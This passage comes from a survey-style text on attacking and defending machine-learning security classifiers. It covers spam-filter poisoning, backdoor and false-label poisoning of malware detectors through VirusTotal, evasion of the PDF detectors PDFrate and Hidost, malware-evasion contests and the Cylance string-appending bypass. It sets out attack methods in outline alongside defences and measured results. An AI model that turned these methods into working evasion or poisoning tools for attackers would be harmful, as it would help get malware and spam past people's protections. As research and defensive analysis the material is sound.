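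A test of the focused attack used 20 normal emails as targets and a training set of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original set, but the correct figure is 6%.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of words in the attack rise far more than the scores of other words fall. The focused attack doesn't need enormous word lists or affect most other mail, so the victim has less reason to notice it.

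### Testing each message before training on it

One defence is to measure what each message does to the filter before accepting it for training. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 20 messages, with and without the message in question, and compared the two versions on 50 others. They repeated this with five random samples and rejected the message if it caused too many extra errors. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of normal messages delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones.

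The test was small, however, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is not wide. An attacker who spread the dictionary over many smaller messages would presumably do less harm with each one. The method also requires ten short training runs for every message, which would be a lot of computation for a large mail service. It failed completely against the focused attack, because that attack affects an email that hasn't arrived yet and the harm can't be detected using the mail already in the collection.

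Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and normal mail, so spam may still mostly score higher than normal mail even when every score is too high. They trained the filter on half of the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then classified no normal mail as spam and only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also classified almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set. The user would no longer lose real mail but would have to sort the spam by hand.

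### What happened to real filters

Some early reports of poisoning were about evasion, which does not rely on corrupting the filter's training data. John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, an open-source spam filter, described two such tests from 2004 in Virus Bulletin. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered copies. In the other, he sent one user 10,000 messages, each with a remote image that revealed when the message had got through. He used the results to find a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images defeats this method.

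Graham-Cumming later attacked his own filter, which retrained itself on every message using its own verdicts as labels. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, to enlarge the amount of spam in the training set. Words from real spam then made up a smaller share of it, which lowered their scores. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter let through 101 of 3,417 real spam messages, compared with a handful before. That is more than 3,000 poisoned messages for every spam delivered. Deleting rarely seen words, or not training on the filter's own verdicts, would defeat the attack. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

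His result depended on an attacker who could only send mail. Google's Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, confirmed that spammers were also supplying Gmail with false labels, the risk that Taylor and colleagues had pointed out. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are good evidence that spammers thought poisoning was worth the effort, but Bursztein gave no figures for how much spam got through as a result, so we can't tell whether it was.

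Bursztein recommended three defences. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to each additional report. This assumes that accounts are harder for an attacker to get than reports. But spammers can buy accounts, and he describes busy black markets in them, which he attributes largely to the limits that online services place on each account.

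Operators can also run the new filter silently alongside the old one and compare their verdicts on the same mail. A large difference might mean that someone has poisoned the data, or that the new filter has learned to catch a new campaign, so somebody has to look at the messages on which the two disagree. If the poison builds up slowly over many retrainings, the two filters may never differ enough to prompt an investigation.

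Bursztein's remaining defence is a set of known attacks and normal content that every new filter must classify correctly before release. Spammers' false reports don't change the set, so it should reveal broad damage like that of the dictionary attack. It can't reveal damage to mail unlike anything in the set, which is the kind of damage a focused attack causes. Its owner also has to keep adding new examples without letting attackers supply them.

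### Malware detectors and borrowed labels

To save experts' time, many developers of malware detectors get their labelled files from services such as VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a file there, about 70 antivirus engines scan it, and subscribers can get both the file and the verdicts. Developers commonly label a file malicious if enough engines flag it.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor attack that assumes the attacker can upload files but can't influence their labels. The attacker gives a batch of harmless files a hidden mark, a particular combination of feature values. The engines correctly label these files harmless, and a detector that trains on them learns to treat the mark as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker then puts the same mark on malware so that the detector will classify it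 as harmless.

One test of a poisoning attack used EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs, with 600,000 training files and 2,351 features per file. The attacker could change feature values directly, with few limits, and used eight features to mark 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set. This reduced the detection of malware with the same mark to under 3% for a detector built from decision trees. Accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

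The attack was much weaker on real files. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could reliably set in arbitrary Windows programs. With marks limited to those features, and again 1% poisoning, the decision-tree detector still caught 56% to 59% of malware carrying the two more conspicuous kinds of mark, and 83% of malware carrying a stealthier kind that imitated combinations already common in harmless files. Only 61% to 66% of the malicious programs that the tool managed to mark still worked afterward.

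Poisoned files with the stealthier mark were harder to remove from the training data. A method that looks for unusual files found all 6,000 poisoned files with either of the conspicuous marks, but also discarded about 11,000 of the 300,000 genuine harmless files. Detection of marked malware then returned to 99%. With the stealthier mark, the same method found only 204 of the 6,000. On these results, an attacker limited to realistic changes had to choose between a strong backdoor that the defender could remove and a weak one that mostly escaped removal. The method worked only after people had narrowed the data to the 32 most important features, which they assumed the attacker would target.

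Later research attacked the labels. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could add a fragment that antivirus engines recognise as malicious to a harmless Android app, in a part of the app that common learned detectors don't examine. The engines then label the app as malware, so the training data for a learned detector pairs an ordinary app's features with a "malicious" label. To avoid contaminating VirusTotal, Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning step on their own collection of about 40,000 apps.

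Lan and colleagues made variants of the TikTok app's feature list and labelled them as malware. Five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, were usually enough to make detectors flag the genuine TikTok app when the detectors were set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless apps. A stricter limit of 0.1% gave some protection. One detector then never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants in its training data, although others still did. General damage was modest, with detection falling by at most 2 percentage points across the five detectors when 1% of the training set was poisoned and the false-alarm limit was 1%.

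A defence that compares each training example with its nearest neighbours did little to protect TikTok. The poisoned variants resembled one another and all had the same false label, so each one's label appeared correct when compared with its neighbours' labels.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to Windows programs and to both kinds of false label, malicious files marked harmless and harmless files marked malicious. Small changes to a file made antivirus engines reverse their verdicts but left the file much the same to a learned detector. Yang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added 100 altered, mislabelled copies of each to the training data. Eight learned detectors then misclassified an average of 92% of the original programs. The 100 copies of each target made up 0.06% of the training set, and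 all 6,000 copies made up 3.7%. The best of six defences still left 82% of the targets misclassified.

Testing on a fixed set of examples would probably not have revealed this attack. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number, was 97.43% on clean data before the attack and never fell below 97.28% afterwards. A developer could protect well-known software by including it in the test set and rejecting any detector that flags, for example, TikTok. This works less well for malware, because the attacker can choose a target the developer has never seen.

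The 92% figure comes from a laboratory imitation of a labelling service with 13 antivirus engines. When Yang and colleagues submitted altered files to VirusTotal, the number of engines that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to about 26 on average, easily enough for a typical dataset builder to label them malware. For the malicious programs, the number fell from about 52 to 29, so most dataset builders would still have labelled them correctly. Causing false alarms this way therefore already looks practical, but getting malware labelled as harmless would require fooling many more engines.

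### Has anyone poisoned a real malware detector?

The closest documented case involves ransomware on VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee reported it, according to AVID (2023), a public database of flaws in AI systems. Someone had used a tool to turn one ransomware file into many mutated variants. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but they still received the name of the original ransomware family. A text headed *added VirusTotal case-study*, written for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, asserts that the variants poisoned the data that learned detectors use to recognise the family. Neither account includes a measured change in any detector's accuracy, so the case shows polluted data but doesn't prove that it harmed a detector.

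There is older evidence that false verdicts can spread between antivirus companies. In an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010, a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. According to Krebs on Security (2015), all ten had been declared dangerous within a week and a half. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors* puts the number of files at 20 and adds that 14 other engines copied Kaspersky's verdicts without checking them.

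In 2015, two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had deliberately tricked competitors' products into flagging good files. BGR's *World's Top Antivirus Firm Accused Of Sabotaging Microsoft And Other Rivals* reported that Eugene Kaspersky denied it. Somebody does seem to have been doing this, since executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had already told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause false alarms in their products, according to the copy of the story in the Lincoln Daily News. The company claimed that an unknown party had manipulated it, too, into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and Steam in November 2012. These reports concern antivirus products in general, and none establishes that a learned detector was retrained on the false verdicts.

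Security executives said at the time that false alarms had become much less of a problem. DV Hardware attributes this partly to companies spending more to eliminate them and no longer accepting a competitor's verdict without checking it. Developers who build training sets from pooled antivirus verdicts still rely on unchecked verdicts.

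## Choosing features that attackers cannot cheaply change: malicious PDFs

Clean, correctly labelled training data does not protect a detector if attackers can freely change the features it relies on. The best-documented example is the detection of malicious PDFs. From 2012 onwards, researchers repeatedly attacked two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, which led others to look for features that were harder to change.

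### How a PDF can carry an attack

A PDF is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts and images, that refer to one another. A PDF viewer starts at a root object and follows the references, so the document has a tree structure. Some objects can contain JavaScript code, and a keyword can make the viewer run that code as soon as someone opens the file, but harmless documents use these functions too.

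An attack also needs a flaw in the program that opens the file. Typically, the JavaScript calls one of Adobe Reader's built-in functions with input that the function mishandles, which lets the attacker run other code on the victim's computer. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) lists 27 major Adobe Reader flaws with working exploits, whose identifiers date from 2008 to 2018. Fifteen of the exploits used JavaScript, seven used embedded Flash animations, and five used other embedded files, such as malformed images.

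### What PDFrate and Hidost measured

Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou published PDFrate in 2012. It measures 202 features of a file's metadata and contents, including the length of the author's name, the number of fonts, the number of JavaScript markers and the total number of pixels in the images. A thousand decision trees, each fitted somewhat differently, then vote on whether the file is malicious.

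Hidost, which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov introduced in 2013, uses yes-or-no features that each record whether a particular path exists in the document's tree. For example, the path /Pages/Count leads from the root through the list of pages to the number of pages. The 2013 version used 6,087 of the about 9 million paths in its collection, keeping only those that appeared in at least 1,000 files.

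Both detectors did very well on files that nobody had altered to evade them. According to Maiorca and colleagues, PDFrate caught 93.27% of malicious files at its strictest setting, with a false positive rate of 0.02%. At looser settings it caught over 99%, with a false positive rate of up to 0.2%. Hidost, tested on about 659,000 files, caught 99.73% of the malicious ones, with a false positive rate of 0.06%.

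Many of the features that PDF malware detectors relied on had little to do with the attack itself. Team Nematode's *Class 9*, a set of university course notes, explains that malicious PDFs rarely contain metadata, because their makers keep the files small, and often lack ordinary paths such as /Pages/Count, because they are badly formed. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) attributes many such differences to attackers' "laziness". An attacker who learns that the detector looks for an author's name can add one without breaking the exploit.

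PDFrate's designers tested this weakness. When they replaced malicious files' values for the six most important features with harmless-looking ones, the detector's accuracy fell by more than 20%. They changed only the feature values and did not modify the PDFs.

### Attacks from 2013 to 2017

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues turned evasion into a search for the best disguise. Their target was Slayer, a detector that counts keywords in a PDF. Write *x* for the original file's keyword counts, *x*′ for the altered counts and *f*(*x*′) for the detector's score, where a higher score means more suspicious. The attacker looks for the *x*′ that minimises

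*f*(*x*′) − λ*g*(*x*′)

where *g*(*x*′) measures how closely the counts resemble those of harmless files, and λ sets how much that resemblance matters. The attacker may only add keywords, up to a fixed number, because deleting them might break the exploit. Without *g*, the search can get stuck at a point where no small change lowers the score, although the detector still flags the file.

A white-box attacker needed to add fewer than ten keywords to evade the simplest version of the detector, which adds up weighted counts. An attacker who had to practise on a stand-in detector could evade most versions with 30 to 40 additions. This too was only a feature-space attack.

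Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto built working malicious PDFs in 2013 with a method they called reverse mimicry. They started with a harmless PDF and inserted JavaScript, a Windows program or another complete PDF containing the attack. The file kept the harmless document's pages, fonts and metadata, so the addition changed few of the features that detectors measured. The attacker didn't need to know those features or their weights. All three versions evaded PDFrate and other detectors that relied on document structure.

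A later test ran several detectors on 500 files with hidden PDFs, 500 with inserted JavaScript and 500 with inserted programs. None of the detectors reliably caught all three types. One that unpacked embedded PDFs did well against hidden PDFs, and one that examined JavaScript did well against inserted JavaScript. Maiorca and colleagues report that combining both kinds of analysis caught every hidden PDF but missed more than 30% of the files with inserted JavaScript or programs.

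In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, then a public web service that estimated the probability that an uploaded PDF was malicious, to find out what an outsider could do with such a service. PDFrate's makers had publicly documented only 135 of its 202 features, so Šrndić and Laskov trained a substitute classifier on those. For each malicious file, they chose 30 harmless files to imitate and kept the most successful version.

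They produced real PDFs by putting the extra material in a part of the file that PDFrate reads but Adobe Reader ignores. Maiorca and colleagues note that PDFrate could have blocked this trick by parsing files the way Adobe Reader does. Better parsing is also the remedy for split words in spam.

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes EvadeML, a program that automatically searches for malicious PDFs that evade a detector and still work. It needs only the detector's score for each file. EvadeML makes many copies of a malicious PDF, randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in them, and opens each copy in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) to check that the attack still works. It then keeps the most promising copies and changes them again. In the configuration that Tong and colleagues later reused, each generation had 48 copies and the search ran for at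 most 20 generations.

QData's project page, *A Tool for Automatically Evading Classifiers for PDF Malware detection*, reports that the search evaded both PDFrate and Hidost with all 500 malicious files in the test. Tong and colleagues later found a bug in how the program extracted Hidost's features. After they fixed it, the search failed against the 2013 version of Hidost for 16% of test files, so the original 100% success rate was too high. The search failed for only 2% against a newer version, which merged similar paths partly to make evasion harder.

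Hiding the scores was not enough to stop such a search. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) used only the detectors' verdicts and a check of whether each altered file still worked, and it also evaded both detectors with every file in its test.

These attacks changed the features that had distinguished past malware from harmless files but left intact whatever the exploit needed to work. Retraining a detector on the evasive files might stop it from treating an author's name as a sign of a harmless document, but the attacker could then imitate another feature of harmless files.

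### Using disagreement as a warning

In 2016, Smutz and Stavrou published a new version of PDFrate that checked how evenly its trees' votes were split. Suppose 950 of 1,000 trees vote that a typical malicious file is malicious. Disguising the file by changing features that only some trees use might reduce this to 400. A simple majority vote would let the file through, but the new version could label it uncertain and warn the user.

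With this approach, the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, because an odd split is suspicious whatever caused it. Maiorca and colleagues report that it worked much better than the original PDFrate against Šrndić and Laskov's attack and also improved detection of reverse mimicry with inserted JavaScript. However, someone has to decide what to do with the uncertain files. The new version had a false positive rate of 0.05% at its ordinary threshold, compared with 0.02% for the original at its strictest setting. Because the settings differ, these figures don't show how much the warning itself raises the false positive rate.

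PDFrate still missed malicious PDFs hidden inside other PDFs because it didn't examine the inner document, so the malicious content couldn't make its trees disagree. Smutz and Stavrou also tested a version that replaced the trees with another kind of classifier, and a white-box attack evaded it completely. An attacker can also keep altering a file until almost every classifier in the ensemble votes that it is harmless.

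### Features that the attack needs

Tong and colleagues searched malicious PDFs for conserved features, the ones an exploit cannot work without. Their program deleted one object at a time and opened what was left in a sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the attack didn't need that object. If the malicious behaviour stopped, the program replaced the object with one from a harmless PDF and tested the file again. A feature remained a candidate only if both deletion and replacement stopped the attack.

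A feature that one exploit needs may be irrelevant to another, so the program combined the results from many files. It discarded a feature if the files that didn't need it outnumbered those that did by at least three to one. This left 8 of the 6,087 features for the 2013 version of Hidost and 7 of 961 for the newer version.

Several of the eight were paths to JavaScript or to actions that start when the document opens. Another was /Pages, the path to the page list. The tested exploits stopped working without it, but harmless PDFs have page lists too, so its presence does little to show whether a file is malicious. Ordinary statistical selection therefore misses such features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to choose eight features, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

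EvadeML never evaded a detector that used only the eight conserved features. But at a false positive rate of 4%, this detector missed 11% of ordinary malicious files, which makes it too inaccurate to use in practice. A detector that flagged every PDF containing JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate.

Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and made adversarial training more realistic by letting the simulated attacker alter any feature except the conserved ones. Without this restriction, the simulated attacker can evade the detector by deleting the exploit, and training then wastes effort on harmless files.

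This table shows how often each detector withstood EvadeML, using 100 malicious files kept out of training:

| How the detector was trained | Hidost, 2013 version | Hidost, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks on any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacks that leave conserved features alone | 87% | 100% |
| Simulated attacks that leave only JavaScript features alone | 100% | 53% |
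| Files produced by EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

Training on EvadeML's files seems at least as good for the 2013 version, but its protection was narrow. When Tong and colleagues tried another attack, which added features chosen by a neural network, most detectors trained on EvadeML's files failed every time, while detectors trained with the conserved features always withstood it. This attack changed lists of features rather than real files, but building real files with the same additions should be fairly easy when the target is Hidost.

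The protection made detection slightly worse. For the newer Hidost, the probability that a random malicious file scored higher than a random harmless one fell from over 99.9% to about 99.8%. The loss was greatest at the very low false positive rates that a mail service would want.

Conserved features can also fail if the detector doesn't record them properly. Reverse mimicry sometimes placed the JavaScript an exploit needed on rare paths that Hidost left out of its list, so Hidost missed it. In another test, Tong and colleagues wrote important keywords in an alternative notation that PDF programs understand but their copy of PDFrate did not. This always defeated a detector that used only conserved features. The version that used all the features and had trained on restricted simulated attacks still caught 98% of the files.

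The usual version of PDFrate, which uses counts and other numbers as features, withstood EvadeML for only 2% of the test files. A version that recorded only whether each feature was zero withstood it for all of them, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. One likely reason is that an attacker can raise a count as far as they like by adding harmless material, but can switch a yes-or-no feature only once. The yes-or-no version was still quite vulnerable to an improved form of Šrndić and Laskov's attack.

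### Who decided what the attacker needed

Finding conserved features required defining what the attacker must achieve. Deleting an object shows whether it matters only if there is a way to test whether the attack still works. Tong and colleagues' program used the sandbox for this test, which checked for signs of malicious behaviour that people had chosen, such as unusual network activity. People also selected the malicious files, set the three-to-one rule and decided that the attacker could delete or replace objects.

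Given those choices, the program found requirements that an expert might have missed. Tong and colleagues thought an expert would choose the JavaScript features. Protecting only those features worked perfectly for the 2013 version of Hidost, but the newer version then withstood only 53% of attacks, compared with 100% when the program's full list was protected. The program did not always do better, but it could test many objects without anyone first assuming which ones mattered.

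If criminals adopt an exploit that needs different objects, refitting the detector with the old list of conserved features could leave it with the wrong restrictions. Someone would have to collect examples of the new exploit, check that the sandbox detects its effects and run the search again. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that effective defences often require knowing which changes attackers can make, and give this as one reason good defences are hard to design.

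### Proving that some changes cannot work

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) chose types of change to a PDF and trained a neural network so that they could prove, for most malicious test files, that no change of those types would evade it. One type was adding anything to a single main branch of the document tree, such as the one that holds the pages, and another was deleting anything from a single branch. Unlike the earlier approach, this did not require knowing which objects an exploit needs.

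Researchers can't test every possible change individually, since the pages branch alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features, but they can calculate a limit on how far the changes could lower a file's score. Suppose a simple detector flags any file that scores above 0. A malicious file scores 5, and the attacker can add any of three items, which change the score by −2, −1 and +1. The lowest possible score is 2, so none of the eight combinations can evade the detector. For a neural network, the calculated limit may be lower than the true minimum. Chen and colleagues trained their network to reduce both its errors on unmodified files and its errors in this calculated worst case.

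The protected columns in this table show the percentage of malicious test files for which they could prove that no change of the given type would succeed:

| Neural network | Harmless files blocked | Additions to one branch | Deletions from one branch | Additions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07% | 0% | 90.25% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on changes to one branch | 0.15% | 0% | 98.51% | 0% |
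| Provable training for changes to one branch | 0.56% | 91.86% | 99.68% | 0% |
| The same, plus additions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.00% | 99.03% | 88.99% |

A value of 0% means there is no guarantee, not that every attack will succeed. With adversarial training, for example, the network withstood one attack on 84.6% of the files when that attack added material to a single branch. A better search might still have found changes that evaded it.

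The guarantees raised the false positive rate from 0.07% to 0.56%, or from 2 to about 15 of the 2,698 harmless PDFs in the test. At those rates, a mail service that handled a million harmless PDFs a day would block 5,600 of them instead of 700.

Attackers could also make changes that the proofs didn't cover. An improved version of EvadeML eventually got every malicious file in the test past the network with provable protection for one branch, but it needed up to 475 feature changes per file, compared with 133 for a network with ordinary training. It completely defeated four detectors, taking between three days and two weeks for each. Against the network with the broadest guarantees, an attack designed around the defence succeeded for 56% of files after three weeks.

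Reverse mimicry took less effort because it starts with a harmless file, while the proofs cover changes to malicious ones. The network with provable protection for one branch caught none of 250 files made this way, and the one with the broadest guarantees caught 50.8%.

Chen and colleagues also built real PDFs from feature lists altered by white-box attacks to check whether the attacks still worked. On average, the neural networks resisted only 0.62% of the altered lists but 94.25% of the PDFs, because the changes often broke the exploit.

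### Reading what the document does

Some detectors analyse the code that carries out an attack rather than the rest of the file. *SAFE-PDF* (2018) examines a PDF's JavaScript with abstract interpretation, which works out what a program could do without running it. Its accuracy was comparable to Hidost's. Another detector, Lux0R, checks which Adobe Reader functions the JavaScript calls. Maiorca and colleagues report that Lux0R still caught most malicious files after its designers added features from many harmless files to them. To change what such a detector measures, an attacker usually has to change how the attack works. But neither detector can catch an exploit that uses no JavaScript, and running documents to observe their behaviour takes much more computing than reading their structure.

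*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) proposes translating each PDF into an intermediate representation, a more uniform description of its contents, and analysing that with a language model. According to the paper, research on malicious PDFs still builds mainly on PDFrate and Hidost, and Hidost's features depend on how well one particular program reads the file.

### What criminals did instead

Criminals did disguise malicious PDFs. Chen and colleagues say they added content from legitimate documents and obscured the contents of their files. Adding legitimate content resembles the researchers' attacks, but it might also fool a person or a simpler scanner, so it doesn't show that criminals were targeting a learned detector. Maiorca and colleagues say that attackers were increasingly using evasion attacks in practice, but describe no criminal case involving EvadeML, an optimised search or reverse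 mimicry.

By the time researchers had developed most of these defences, criminals had largely moved on from PDFs. Maiorca and colleagues call PDFs the most dangerous type of document for spreading malware from 2010 to 2014, after which Microsoft Office files replaced them. Of the 27 Adobe Reader flaws on their list, 17 have identification numbers from 2009 to 2011 and only five from 2014 to 2018. People continued to find flaws in Adobe Reader, but attackers exploited few of them.

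Changes to the programs that open PDFs also affected which attacks were possible. An update that fixes a flaw stops the exploit even if the detector misses the file, but many users install updates late. Maiorca and colleagues expected the planned retirement of Flash to discourage attacks that depended on it. Laboratory tests did not always reflect such changes. Chen and colleagues checked their evasive files with Adobe Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP, so their results show that the files could harm an old system, but not whether they could harm a fully updated one.

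## Testing Windows and email malware detectors against evasion

Most of the attacks on PDFrate and Hidost were tried against the detector alone. Commercial security products for Windows and email combine learned detectors with signatures, lists of trusted files and other checks, so an attacker who fools the learned detector may still fail to get any malware through.

### What a static detector reads

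A static detector examines a program without running it, so it can block a malicious file before it does any harm. Many of these detectors use features that people have chosen. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) used 2,350 of them. Some describe the file's headers, the functions it imports from Windows, and the names and sizes of its sections, which are the blocks that hold code and data. Others count readable strings such as file paths and web addresses, or record how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look, which helps identify compressed or encrypted content. MalConv, the neural network mentioned earlier, works from the raw bytes instead.

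One misplaced byte can break a Windows program, as Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) warn in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*. But the file format leaves a lot of room for changes that don't affect what the program does. Every file starts with a header for the obsolete DOS system, and current versions of Windows need only six bytes of it. Sections often have unused space between them, Windows ignores extra data at the end of the file, and a program can import functions it never calls.

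Suppose one feature is the share of a file's bytes that look random. A 100-kilobyte malicious program contains 80 kilobytes of encrypted content, which looks random, so the value is 80%. If the attacker adds 100 kilobytes of ordinary text that the program never reads, the value falls to 40% and the program runs as before.

The amount an attacker has to add to a file depends partly on the detector. An attacker who knows a neural network's weights can calculate which byte values would lower its score most. Demetrio and colleagues did this to several networks that read raw bytes. They added at most 4 kilobytes per file, and detection rates dropped within 5 to 20 rounds of adjustment. This calculation doesn't work on a detector made of decision trees, so they tried inserting pieces of harmless programs and kept whatever lowered the score. That took between 10 and 500 queries to the detector and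 added about 700 kilobytes per file on average.

### From evasion rates to infections

Suppose an attacker alters 100 malicious files that a detector used to catch, and the detector now passes 80 of them. If the changes broke half of those 80 files, only 40 are still dangerous. If the product's other checks catch 30 of the 40, 10 get through, so the evasion rate for the whole product is 10% rather than 80%. The attacker may also have needed thousands of queries to find the right changes, and a company can limit queries or notice an unusual number of them.

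Setting a detector to a lower false positive rate makes it easier to evade, because the attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as far. Anderson and colleagues set their detector to a false positive rate of about 1%, while Kaspersky set a model of its own to 1 in 100,000. On a network with 100,000 harmless programs, the first setting would cause about 1,000 false alarms and the second would cause one.

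### An attacker who sees only verdicts

Anderson and colleagues tested how well an attacker could evade a detector while seeing only its verdicts. They used reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error. The program chose a change to a malware file, such as renaming a section, adding an unused import or compressing the whole file, and submitted the result to the detector. It received 10 points if the detector classified the file as harmless and none otherwise. It could make up to ten changes to each file and 50,000 in all during training. The target was a research model made of decision trees and trained on 100,000 files, which caught 90% of malware at the 1% setting.

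They then tried the trained program on up to 200 new files from each of four collections. As a control, they made changes to the same files at random. They also uploaded the results to VirusTotal, where 65 antivirus engines scanned them:

| Malware | Evaded the model: learned changes | Evaded the model: random changes | Engines detecting it, before and after learned changes (median) | Engines detecting it, before and after random changes (median) |
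|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% | 54, then 26 | 54, then 16 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 52.5, then 16.5 | 44.5, then 9.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% | 57, then 25 | 56.5, then 20 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 49, then 18 | 49, then 21 |

The learned changes were hardly better than random ones. With at most 200 files per collection, a lead of one percentage point is two files or fewer. In three of the four collections, fewer VirusTotal engines detected the malware after random changes than after learned ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that static detectors do worse after almost any change to a file than that the program had learned to evade them. Without the random control, a 24% evasion rate would have looked like the result of learning. Anderson and colleagues also caution that the engines on VirusTotal are not the vendors' full products.

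Even these modest rates may overstate the attack's success. The program was supposed to make only changes that kept a file working, but when Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, two did not work properly. The program also described each file with the same features that the detector used, which the researchers expected to give better results than a real attacker would get.

Retraining the detector on 1,543 evasive ransomware files reduced ransomware's evasion rate from 12% to 8%. However, the attacking program was not retrained against the new detector. The software that modified the files also left unusual section names in them, so the new detector may partly have learned to recognise that software.

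### The contests of 2019 to 2021

In an annual contest, people attacked the detectors instead of the learning program. In the first contest, according to Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received three research models with all their weights and had to get 50 malicious files past them without breaking the files. One model was MalConv. Another was a version of MalConv in which no part of a file can count as evidence that it is harmless, so adding harmless material should not help. The third used decision trees and hand-built features. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) says that several contestants completely bypassed all three models at once.

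Endgame, a security company that co-sponsored the contest, warned that none of the models was good enough for real use. The organisers had adjusted the thresholds so that every model caught all 50 original files. Contestants still evaded the models, even though both versions of MalConv flagged more than half of harmless programs at those settings. The decision trees flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000.

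The 2020 contest gave attackers less information. They had full access to one model and could only query the other two, which other contestants had submitted. If two attackers tied, the one who had used fewer queries won. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) says that about 60 people registered and five got at least one working file past at least one model. The models checked files 5,654 times in total.

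The organisers at first named the wrong winner. While fixing a small bug, they had introduced another that, for the last five days, made their system accept every altered file as working, even if it crashed. Once they found the error, first prize went to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who had got all their files past all three models. One of the two models hidden from other contestants was their own.

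CUJO AI then used VirusTotal to compare ten of the original files with modified versions. On average, 79% of the engines detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' versions. Adding sections of meaningless data to the files lowered detection to 65%, and wrapping them in an ordinary self-extracting archive lowered it to 53%. As in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, crude changes did about as well as carefully chosen ones.

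A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won the prize for the best defence. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes their detector, which combines several kinds of classifier with a "stateful" defence, meaning it takes earlier submissions into account. The team also tried to reduce the difference between how the detector reads a file and how Windows handles it. They chose these measures by studying how attackers might get in, and more labelled malware would not have led them to the same choices.

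By 2021 the defences had improved. Six models qualified for that year's contest by keeping false positives under 1% on a separate set of files. Contestants submitted almost 90,000 altered files, and the best models missed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). For the first time, no contestant got every file past every model.

That 0.2% is an average over all submissions, including many failures, so it is a poor measure of what skilled attackers can do. The leading contestants each got between 25 and 32 malicious files past all six models. The winners, again Ceschin and Botacin, achieved 196 evasions with 600 queries, counting each model separately. That is about three queries per evasion, so only a very strict query limit would have stopped them. They had again submitted their own model, which won the defenders' prize. The contest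 also included phishing-page detectors built for the occasion, and most contestants needed only 5 to 8 queries to evade them.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that the same weakness existed in a commercial product, Cylance PROTECT, which is antivirus software that uses a neural network to classify programs. Skylight's researchers found that the software relied heavily on strings and strongly favoured files containing strings from a particular video game. They could therefore disguise malware by adding a list of strings to the end of the file, without changing the malicious code. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

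The attack was in effect a good-word attack applied to a program instead of an email. Graham had hoped that training each spam filter on its owner's mail would stop spammers from guessing the right words. Cylance's customers, however, all relied on the same model, so a list that worked on one computer would probably work on the others. Skylight called the attack a "universal bypass", but Cylance disputed that description.

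SC Media traces the problem to Cylance's decision to whitelist certain files from the game, perhaps to avoid false positives. The whitelisting gave attackers a way to make malware look harmless.

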